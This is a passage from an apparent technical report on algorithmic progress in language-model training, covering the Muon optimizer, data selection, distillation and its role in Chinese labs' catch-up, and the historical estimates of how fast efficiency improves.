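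Lower precision makes a run faster and cheaper without changing the number of operations, so it doesn't reduce training compute measured in FLOP. The gain is also easy to count twice, as in Byrnes's example of chip utilization, because the rated speed of chips designed for lower-precision numbers already includes it. These gains can't continue for long, since going from 16 bits to 4 is only two halvings and no number takes less than one bit.

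### The Muon optimizer

For years the standard optimizer was AdamW, which treats each weight separately. For each one, it keeps two running averages, one of the gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would affect the loss, and one of the squared gradient. It then divides the first average by the square root of the second.

Muon treats a whole matrix of weights together. In DeepSeek-V4, each step goes roughly like this:

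1. Compute the gradient G for the matrix.
2. Add it to a fading total of earlier gradients: M ← 0.95M + G. This is the momentum, which smooths out differences between batches.
3. Orthogonalize the result, which makes the update equally strong in every direction.
4. Rescale the update to about the size AdamW would use, shrink the weights slightly, and apply it.

The third step, orthogonalization, distinguishes Muon. Any matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe a set of independent directions and Σ lists the matrix's strength in each. Muon sets all the strengths to 1, which leaves UVᵀ. An update with strength 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another would normally move the weights 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second. After orthogonalization, it moves them equally far in both.

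Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with matrix multiplications. It scales the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1, calls the result X, and repeats

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

which changes each strength *s* to as + bs³ + cs⁵. DeepSeek first uses a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. A strength of 0.01 then becomes 0.034, 0.118, 0.400 and 1.09 in four rounds. After eight rounds, DeepSeek switches to gentler coefficients for two more, which bring the strengths very close to 1.

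A good implementation of Muon adds less than 10% to the computation in each training step. Muon also stores one running total per weight, while AdamW stores two (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). Developers still use AdamW for some parts of the model, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers.

When Moonshot scaled Muon up to a test model with 53 billion parameters, the scores that attention uses to compare tokens quickly passed 1,000, a level that often makes training unstable. For K2, Moonshot used a modified version called MuonClip, which tracks the largest score in each attention head (one of several units that compare tokens in parallel). If that score passes 100, MuonClip shrinks the weights that produce it. For example, if the score is 400, MuonClip halves the weights on both sides of the comparison, which brings the score down to 100. K2's largest scores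 stayed at the limit at first, then fell below it on their own after about 30% of the training steps. The loss did not spike during the run.

Other developers have also adopted it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and the Chinese company Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the models that use it. Kimi K3 uses a version that treats each attention head separately.

### Does Muon halve the cost of training?

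The claim that Muon needs only half as much compute as AdamW comes from an earlier Moonshot study by Liu and colleagues. According to *MuonAll* (2025), the study also produced Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. *Muon* (2025) later reported a similar saving, with the optimizer needing 48–52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. But *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) puts the saving at only 10–15% of the training tokens.

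Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful test of new optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They suspected that many had looked good because their inventors compared them with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied training recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, changing only AdamW's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, made training up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double training speed without being better than a well-tuned AdamW.

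"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, the researchers tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time until no change helped much. For the largest, they predicted the best settings from the smaller runs. They then calculated how many tokens a well-tuned AdamW would need to match each result.

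No optimizer tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon and other optimizers that treat weights as matrices were consistently the best, but their advantage shrank from 1.3–1.4× in the smallest models to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon no longer improved benchmark results, averaging 66.98% on a set of standard tests against 67.15% for AdamW. A curve fitted to these runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

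That forecast goes well beyond the data, and later experiments suggest that the advantage need not disappear. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used theoretical rules to adjust the learning rate and other settings with model size. Muon then kept an advantage of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly vanished when they used the wrong rules. They also point out that loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, so a small tuning mistake can create or hide the entire effect.

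*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) again found a gain of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. Holding the overall size of each weight matrix constant during training raised the gain to 20–30%, and the gain grew with longer training. This version also beat AdamW in one comparison at 8 billion parameters, though the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

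The controlled evidence better supports a gain from Muon of roughly 1.1× to 1.4× than one of 2×. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 show that Muon works in models with more than a trillion parameters, and two competing companies probably wouldn't have adopted it if their own tests had shown no benefit. But the two models don't show how large the benefit is at that size, because a direct comparison would mean paying for the whole training run twice. K2 was also trained on about 475 tokens per active parameter, more than any model in the 2025 study. In that study, another matrix-based optimizer, Soap, overtook Muon when small models were trained on a lot of data.

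### Data selection and mid-training

In their experiments, Patel and Han attributed a much larger gain to better data than to changes to the model. The basic idea is to replace largely unprocessed web text with text from which the model learns more per token. For V4, DeepSeek filtered out pages that software had generated in bulk from templates, kept mathematics and code as core parts of the collection, and added long documents such as scientific papers. Moonshot also checks its data for quality and correctness, and tests its choices in small experiments. Both companies now use some text written by models.

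Byrnes offers a rough example of how much data selection can matter. Nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost about $73 to train, against roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that people linked to on Reddit, while Karpathy trained nanochat on a carefully selected collection of educational pages. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving could come from 8× better data, 6× cheaper hardware, 5× better learning algorithms and 2.5× faster software. Data is the largest factor in this split, which is a plausibility check rather than a measurement.

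Many developers now also change the mix of data during training. After training the model on a broad collection, they give it more of the material it will need later, such as harder mathematics, code and long documents, in a stage called mid-training. The model still learns by predicting the next token. In V4's mid-training, DeepSeek added data from AI agents' work to improve the model's coding. It also lengthened the training texts in stages, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000, 64,000 and then a million.

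Mid-training probably helps reinforcement learning more than its effect on pretraining loss would suggest. A model that has already seen similar work is more likely to succeed occasionally at a hard task, which gives it something to learn from. This benefit is hard to measure separately because much of it appears only after reinforcement learning, and people credit the higher scores to the reinforcement learning.

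### Which costs fall, and by how much?

These changes save money in different places:

| Change | Pretraining | Running the model | Long reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| More experts, few of them active | Less compute for the same loss | Less computation, more memory | Cheaper attempts |
| Compressed, sparse or linear attention | Saves mainly on long texts | Large saving on long inputs | Large saving on long attempts |
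| Lower precision | Same FLOP, less time | Less memory, often faster | Cheaper attempts |
| Muon | Probably 1.1–1.4× fewer tokens | No direct effect | Little direct effect |
| Better data and mid-training | Fewer tokens for the same ability | Saves if a smaller model is enough | More tasks within reach |

Attention matters most for reinforcement learning because the attempts are long. Generating attempts took more than two-fifths of Xiaomi's reinforcement-learning budget for its larger model. Generating long text more efficiently directly reduces that part of the budget. DeepSeek also rewrote the software that moves tokens between experts, which made generation up to 1.96 times as fast in cases like reinforcement learning.

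Developers will accept slightly higher loss in pretraining to reduce the computation needed for long outputs. Moonshot found that doubling the number of attention heads in its test models lowered the loss by 0.5–1.2%. But with 128,000 tokens of text, going from 64 heads to 128 would have increased the computation needed to run its K2 model by 83%. Moonshot kept 64, half as many as DeepSeek-V3 has.

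The combined effect can be large. V4-Flash has about a third as many active parameters as V3.2, but before post-training it scored higher on 17 of the 24 benchmarks in DeepSeek's comparison. It did especially well on knowledge and long texts, and worse on a few tests of mathematics and code. DeepSeek credits the architecture, the data and the training method together, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

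Moonshot claims that Kimi K3's architecture, data and training methods make it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. If the changes to the connections between layers account for 1.25× of that, everything else together contributed about 2×. The 2.5× gain is close to the historical rate for pretraining, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated at slightly less than 3× a year. Pretraining therefore seems to have improved at its usual pace, which wouldn't explain why AI began improving faster in 2024, though one company's figure can't settle the matter.

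## What do models gain by learning from other models?

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to find good solutions by trial and error. Once it has found them, a developer can train a second model (the student) on the outputs of the first (the teacher) with much less compute. This is called distillation. It helps explain how small models became good at mathematics so quickly in 2025. It also distorts measurements of algorithmic progress, because researchers usually leave out the compute that went into the teacher.

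### Three kinds of distillation

In the simplest form of learning from another model, a teacher model answers a large set of questions, and a student model learns to predict those answers token by token, as in pretraining. The developer needs only the teacher's text.

In the second kind, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a 60% chance of coming next and "therefore" 30%. The student learns about both words, whereas a written solution would show it only the one the teacher chose. Over enough samples, both methods train the student toward the same result, according to Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 study by an American AI company. But companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal the necessary probabilities, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, so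 competitors can use only the text those models produce.

Both methods train the student on text the teacher generated. When the student later generates its own text, it makes mistakes the teacher would not make, and it has not been trained to recover from them. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into.

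On-policy distillation solves this problem by having the student write the attempt and the teacher grade every token. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) gives the standard loss, which in simpler notation is

loss = average over attempts of Σₜ Σᵥ S(v) × ln(S(v) / T(v))

Here *t* runs over the positions in the attempt, and *v* runs over all the tokens that could come next at each position. S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to *v* after the same preceding text. The inner sum, called the reverse KL divergence, is zero when the two models give every token the same probability and positive otherwise.

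Calculating it for every possible token is expensive, so many developers look only at the token that the student actually wrote and give it the reward

r = ln(T / S)

If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the reward is ln(0.05/0.5) ≈ −2.3. If the student gave it 0.4 and the teacher 0.8, the reward is ln(0.8/0.4), or about +0.7. These rewards replace the advantage in GRPO, and the rest of the training step is much the same.

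### Why it teaches more per attempt

A pass-or-fail grade provides at most one bit of information, whether the attempt has 100 tokens or 100,000. In on-policy distillation, the amount grows with the length of the attempt. Most of the rewards for individual tokens are probably close to zero, since two competent models agree on most tokens. But even if they disagreed at only 4% of positions, as the base and trained models did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a 10,000-token attempt would contain 400 useful corrections.

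The rewards also show where an attempt went wrong. In one example from Thinking Machines, a small student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher gave the largest penalties to the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning. The wrong final answer got no penalty, because it followed from what the student had already written. Basic GRPO would have penalised every token in the attempt equally.

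The method can't reward a student for a token it never writes, so developers usually train the student on written solutions first. Alibaba did this for its smaller vision models (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that the teacher and student also need compatible ways of reasoning, and that a teacher with higher scores doesn't help if it has nothing new to teach.

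### DeepSeek-R1's students

The best-known example of distillation used only written solutions. DeepSeek trained six smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1. They went through the examples two or three times and had no reinforcement learning of their own. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these scores:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
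|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0% | 65.0% |
| R1 student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| R1 student, Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| R1 student, Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| R1 student, Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| R1 student, Llama 8B | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| R1 student, Llama 70B | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% |

An earlier 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made for mathematics scored 7.9% on the same AIME, so the gain at that size was probably very large. It was also narrow, since the 7B student scored six times as high as GPT-4o in mathematics but slightly lower on science questions. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) compared models before and after distillation on a broader, mostly Chinese set of tasks, and found an overall improvement of only 1.63% for the Qwen models and 2.65% for the Llama models. Several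 models got worse at understanding text.

DeepSeek also trained a 32B Qwen model with reinforcement learning instead of distillation. After more than 10,000 steps, it scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a 32B model trained on just 920 of R1's solutions to old AIME problems did better than three models trained by reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of problems. However, R1 produced those solutions after a much larger training run of its own.

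### How much cheaper than reinforcement learning?

Alibaba made the most direct comparison in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). It took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from written solutions and continued its training in two ways:

| Training | AIME 2024 | Solved within 64 attempts | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | 90.0% | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
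| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave a better result than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU-hours. Alibaba also takes the middle column as a sign that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, widened the range of problems the model could solve. That is weak evidence, since the difference is one problem out of the 30 on each year's AIME.

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with a similar model, which on-policy distillation raised from 60% to 70%. It estimated by extrapolation that reaching 70% with more written solutions would have taken about 2 million prompts. On-policy distillation needed a ninth of the compute if the written solutions already existed, and a thirtieth if the developer had to generate them. Both figures leave out the compute for the 400,000 written solutions that the model had learned from at the start. Including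 it for both methods reduces the 30-fold difference to about fourfold.

In another test, Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning and then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched the trained model using 50 to 100 times less compute. Thinking Machines thinks this is because reinforcement learning spends most of its compute searching for a good strategy, which a student model can then learn quickly. Someone still has to run that search before a student can learn from it.

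Results from 2026 also favour distillation, though some training runs were unstable. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) used a new variant of on-policy distillation to raise a 1.7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 10% to above 41% in 150 updates, while GRPO reached about 25%. On a set of logic puzzles, ordinary on-policy distillation collapsed partway through training, but the model trained with the new variant outscored its teacher, so a student isn't always limited to its teacher's score.

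The type of solution a student learns from also matters. Reasoning traces, which write out the teacher's working, are 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary answers and take more compute to train on. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained students of five sizes on each set. Among students of equal size, those trained on reasoning traces usually did better. But at equal training compute, a larger student trained on short answers usually did as well as or better than a smaller one trained on reasoning traces. Reasoning traces were worth the extra compute only on open-ended tasks and for students with at least 7 billion parameters.

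### Pretraining on text that models write

Developers also use models to write or rewrite pretraining text. Rewriting exposes a model to the same facts in many wordings, which helps when good text is scarce. In Moonshot's tests for Kimi K2, training once on ten rewritten versions of the text, instead of ten times on the original, raised accuracy on factual questions from 23.8% to 28.9%. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, notes that OpenAI promoted its use of synthetic pretraining data when it released GPT-5. The researcher suspects that other Western laboratories also train on text from their own earlier models.

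Errors and omissions can accumulate when models learn from text generated by other models. If a fact appears in one document in a million, and a model reproduces it at the same rate, a sample of a million documents from the model has a 37% chance of missing the fact. A new model trained only on that sample can't learn it, and neither can any later model trained in the same way. Researchers call this gradual loss "model collapse". Keeping the original text in every round of training prevents facts from disappearing this way, and checking the generated text can remove many errors.

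A model can get worse even when it trains on its own answers. Thinking Machines tried this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. This may be because each batch differs slightly from the model's average output, so the first updates change the model a little and the data no longer matches it.

But self-generated text also helped in the same study. When Thinking Machines trained a smaller model on company documents alone, its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 45%. Replacing 30% of the documents with chat answers from the original model kept the score at 79%. Mixed and selected data looks much safer than a model's raw output. However, both experiments involved short additional training, and many rounds of pretraining could have different effects.

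### The teacher's missing compute

A distilled model can look much more efficient than the methods behind it. Take a hypothetical student with 7 billion parameters that cost 4 × 10²³ FLOP to pretrain. Its teacher is R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The 800,000 examples contain about 4 billion tokens, and the student goes through them three times:

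- Generating the examples: 2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- Training the student on them: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10⁹) ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Together these add only 0.2% to the student's pretraining compute. If the student then matches R1 on some test, its apparent gain in efficiency depends on what the total includes:

| Compute included | Total FLOP | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| The student and the distillation | 4 × 10²³ | 10× |
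| Also a tenth of R1's training, shared among ten students | 8 × 10²³ | 5× |
| Also all of R1's training | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.9× |

The first row measures how few resources a follower needs to catch up once R1 exists. It doesn't measure how much training methods have improved, because the developer couldn't have made this student without R1. Estimates of catch-up progress usually take the same approach as the first row.

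It is often impossible to work out how much of a model's ability came from other models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to pretrain R1's base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not add them deliberately. R1 may therefore have gained an unmeasured amount from those models.

Even the most capable public models can learn from other models whose training compute isn't counted in their own. Interconnects reports that leading laboratories use unreleased models to generate training data, and attributes an early Claude Sonnet's lead over the larger Opus partly to distillation from Opus. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which developers train several specialists and combine them in one student, using the teacher from the relevant field for each question. The student can then be better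 overall than any of its teachers, but its own training compute leaves out most of the compute used to create those abilities.

### Does distillation explain China's fast following?

Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones with much less compute. In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, argued in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that distillation is central to how the Chinese laboratories do this. The advisory calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and links the practice to DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

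The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic concludes that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models. It has an interest in that conclusion because it competes with these laboratories and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, but the traffic is good evidence that the laboratories valued Claude's outputs.

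China's government rejects the accusations. Its commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The foreign ministry credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

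Several Western specialists also think the effect is exaggerated. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that written solutions mainly give a model a good start, and the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. R1-Zero learned to reason without such a start. Chinese companies could also pay local experts to write solutions, though this would cost more. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback and would hurt the independent laboratories most.

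natolambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3 (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). He also says that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that distillation contributes a shrinking share of the final result as reinforcement learning grows.

Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve their models meaningfully, and considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. But another model needed only 920 of R1's solutions, which weren't deliberately selected, to beat models trained by reinforcement learning. A small number of exchanges could therefore matter in a narrow field.

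Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, less than the roughly tenfold compute gap between the two groups. If effective compute grows 12× a year, as in the earlier worked example, a threefold saving is worth about five months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. On these rough numbers, the lag might be around nine months without distillation. Distillation would then explain much of why Chinese models follow so closely, but the laboratories would still need strong pretraining and reinforcement learning of their own to be only nine months behind without it.

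## How fast do algorithms improve, according to historical data?

Researchers estimate the overall rate of algorithmic progress by collecting data on many released models and estimating how quickly the compute needed for a given result has fallen. Adding up the savings from Muon, sparse experts, better data and other techniques wouldn't give a reliable total, because the savings overlap and the closed laboratories publish few of theirs. Central estimates of the overall rate range from 1.6× to about 60× a year. Much of that range comes from measuring different things, but each estimate is also very uncertain.

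### The regression on models from 2012 to 2023

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which produced the figure of slightly less than 3× a year. The paper gathered results for more than 400 language models, 231 of which had the necessary details: loss, release date, number of parameters and amount of training text. The losses were measured on two collections of Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection that researchers have long used.

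They fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data both become more useful every year:

loss = A / (N × e^(a×t))^α + B / (D × e^(b×t))^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the time in years since a reference date. A, B, α and β are the constants of an ordinary scaling law. The new terms, a and b, are the annual rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. If a is 0.5, for example, a model built a year later performs as if it had e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as many parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two rates add, and the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

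The preferred fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which equals an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives nearly the same range, 2–6× a year.

Separating the effect of better methods from that of scale requires models of similar size, trained on similar amounts of text, from different years. Such comparisons are scarce, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. They tested each version by fitting it to all but one of the models and predicting the loss of the model left out, repeating this for every model. The ten versions that predicted best gave a combined halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months, which corresponds to between 1.6× and 256× a year.

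The interval for the preferred version has since widened too. Anson Ho reports in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that updated data give a range of 1.5× to 64× a year, still centred on about 3×. The researcher Parker Whitfill found a bug in the original code, but fixing it changed the numbers little. Small changes to the fitting procedure can move most of the credit from data efficiency to parameter efficiency, but they affect the total less.

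Extending the trend across 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×. Training compute grew about a million times over the same period, so better methods accounted for roughly 42% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale. But no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000×. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured a total gain of less than 8× in very small models from all the innovations it tested, which suggests that the 22,000× figure applies only at large scale, if at all.

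Algorithms have a smaller share in the same regression when progress is measured by how much the models' predictions improved. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated this share using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be introduced. They attributed 60–95% of the improvement to scale and 5–40% to algorithms. Algorithms accounted for only about 5% of the improvement between an early Transformer of 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019, because GPT-2 was so much larger and OpenAI trained it on so much more text.

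### Whitfill's criticism

The regression assumes that every developer has equally good methods on a given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that this is false, which can bias the regression's estimate because developers choose how much to scale up after seeing how good their methods are.

He simplifies the formula to data alone and adds a term, ε, for how far a developer's methods are ahead of the average for that year:

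ln(loss) = constant − β × ln D − c × t − β × ε

The rate of progress is c / β, the effect of a year divided by the effect of data. This estimate can be biased because ε is not observed. Suppose the developers with the best methods also train on the most text. Their models do well for both reasons, but the estimate of β includes both effects, so it is too high and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If developers with good methods instead use less text because they need less, more text seems to help less than it does, and the regression overestimates the rate of progress.

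Either pattern is plausible. A company with skilled engineers may be good at both collecting data and designing models. But a company that only wants the best model has less reason to pay for a huge training run if better methods already put it ahead. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports the premise that developers differ, finding that proprietary methods contribute as much as shared progress to the efficiency of smaller models.

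Whitfill compares two values of β to show how large the error could be. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the methods fixed give about 0.37, while the regression gives about 0.04. If β is nine times too small and everything else is right, the estimated rate of progress is nine times too high. Correcting this would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years and reduce the annual gain from 2.7× to about 1.12×.

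Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and part of the gap probably has another cause. The experimental value comes from a scaling law with a floor on loss, while the regression's preferred version has no floor because the data weren't sufficient to estimate one. Total loss falls more slowly, in percentage terms, than loss above the floor, so a formula without a floor needs a smaller β. It would also need a smaller c, so the ratio of the two could stay about the same. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report that adding a floor made no practical difference to their halving times. The ninefold correction is therefore probably too large, though the bias may still be serious.

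Whitfill also simulated the problem with the real dataset sizes and dates. He set the true rate of improvement in data efficiency at 45% a year and varied the correlation between a developer's methods and its use of data. The regression gave a rate of 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much he assumed developers differ. The criticism applies to nearly every estimate based on released models, because the developers chose their own compute. Experiments avoid this problem by fixing the compute in advance.

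### From loss to benchmark scores

Loss on Wikipedia articles misses most of what post-training does. In late 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues replaced it with the ability scores behind the ECI, which combine many benchmarks. They assumed that a model's ability depends on its training compute F in a simple way:

ability = k × ln F + b

The constant k measures how much additional compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k requires models that differ only in compute. The estimate uses three families from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), each with four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute raises ability by about 0.39 units. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 0.56 units.

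Given k, the formula gives b for any model whose ability and compute are known. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Producing the same rise with compute alone would take e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 times as much of it, so efficiency improved about 6× a year. The same calculation for the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, gives about 9× a year.

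This approach avoids one weakness of the older regression because it estimates k from models that use the same methods. But it relies on only twelve models, and the estimate varies widely with the family used, from 4× a year for Llama 2 and 5× for the first Llama to 20× for Llama 3.1. A smaller k raises the estimate in two ways, because it leaves more of the improvement for b to explain and makes each unit of b equivalent to more compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. Across all three families, including statistical error, the range is 1× to 50× a year.

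The 6× figure excludes distilled models where they can be identified. It includes gains from post-training because the scores come from finished models. However, there is little public information on how much compute post-training takes, so Anson Ho thinks this and similar estimates still mostly reflect pretraining.

The same kind of calculation can use METR's time horizon instead of the ECI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives algorithmic progress of about 3.5× a year this way, and Anson Ho gives a range of 2× to 40×. If training compute grows 4.5× a year, better methods account for 46% of the growth in the time horizon, compared with 52% in the ECI calculation. Both shares are close to the 42% from the first regression, even though the measures of capability are very different.

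These shares don't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. In the time-horizon paper, developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. If all compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would grow half as fast too, because developers would run fewer experiments and find fewer new algorithms.

### How little compute does a given score take?

The highest well-known estimate uses the simplest method. In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, Scher chose several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, he listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had. These models form the efficiency frontier for that score. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope shows how fast the required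 compute fell.

The models date from March 2023 to September 2025, and twelve scores had enough models to fit a trend line. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction in required compute per year. Scher also calculated a weighted average, giving more weight to scores he trusted more and none to the highest ones, which had very recent and sparse data. The weighted average was a 57-fold reduction per year, which he rounds to 60-fold. Required compute halved every 2.9 months at the median rate and every two months at the weighted average rate.

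Individual slopes ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year. The 30,000× slope belongs to the 45-point level. Without that level, the weighted average would fall from 57× to about 25×. The median is a better summary of results this scattered.

One commenter objected that two wasteful models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving the results. Both are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If a wasteful model is the first to reach a score, the next efficient one seems to show enormous progress. For example, Grok 3 was the first to reach the 45-point level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with much less compute, a difference too large to be explained by a week of algorithmic progress.

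Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter accepted that the specific claim was wrong, but still thought the method unreliable because its results varied so widely. By the end of the discussion, their forecasts for the following year were fairly close. The commenter expected a reduction of about 13×, and Scher expected 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

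Starting points remain a more general problem even after dropping two models. GPT-4 is the first model in the data at the 5-, 10-, 15- and 20-point levels, though less capable models had probably passed the lowest of these earlier with less compute. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, perhaps with less compute, but it had no good compute estimate. Including such models could lower the starting points and flatten the lines. Errors in the compute estimates can also distort the results, because a model whose compute is greatly underestimated will usually look like a new record. Early versions of the analysis gave about 200× a year until Scher corrected the figures for a few models.

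Newer models have other advantages on this index. Developers may have tuned them to its benchmarks, and some questions may have leaked into their training data. The index also gives a lot of weight to tasks that require tools, which few developers trained models to use in 2023. The analysis uses each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting, so it counts gains from longer answers as gains in training efficiency.

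Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute, and scored higher. A tenfold saving in that time is equivalent to about 40× a year. But the newer model costs more to run, because it writes many more tokens at a similar price per token.

Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried nearly the same method as Scher in an appendix and found a central estimate of 10× a year, with results from 2× to 400×. They considered it less reliable than their main approach. Scher disagrees because his method uses many more models than the twelve that determine k. He also deliberately includes distilled models. This suits an estimate of catch-up progress, but not an estimate of how fast the algorithms themselves improve.

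### Falling prices

Training compute is often secret, but prices are public. *The Price of Progress* uses them to estimate how quickly the cost of running a model falls. Its authors multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price they could find, from April 2024 on. They then fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × t

where s is the benchmark score and t is time in years. The term with s accounts for the higher price of better performance, and β₂ shows how prices change when performance stays the same. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

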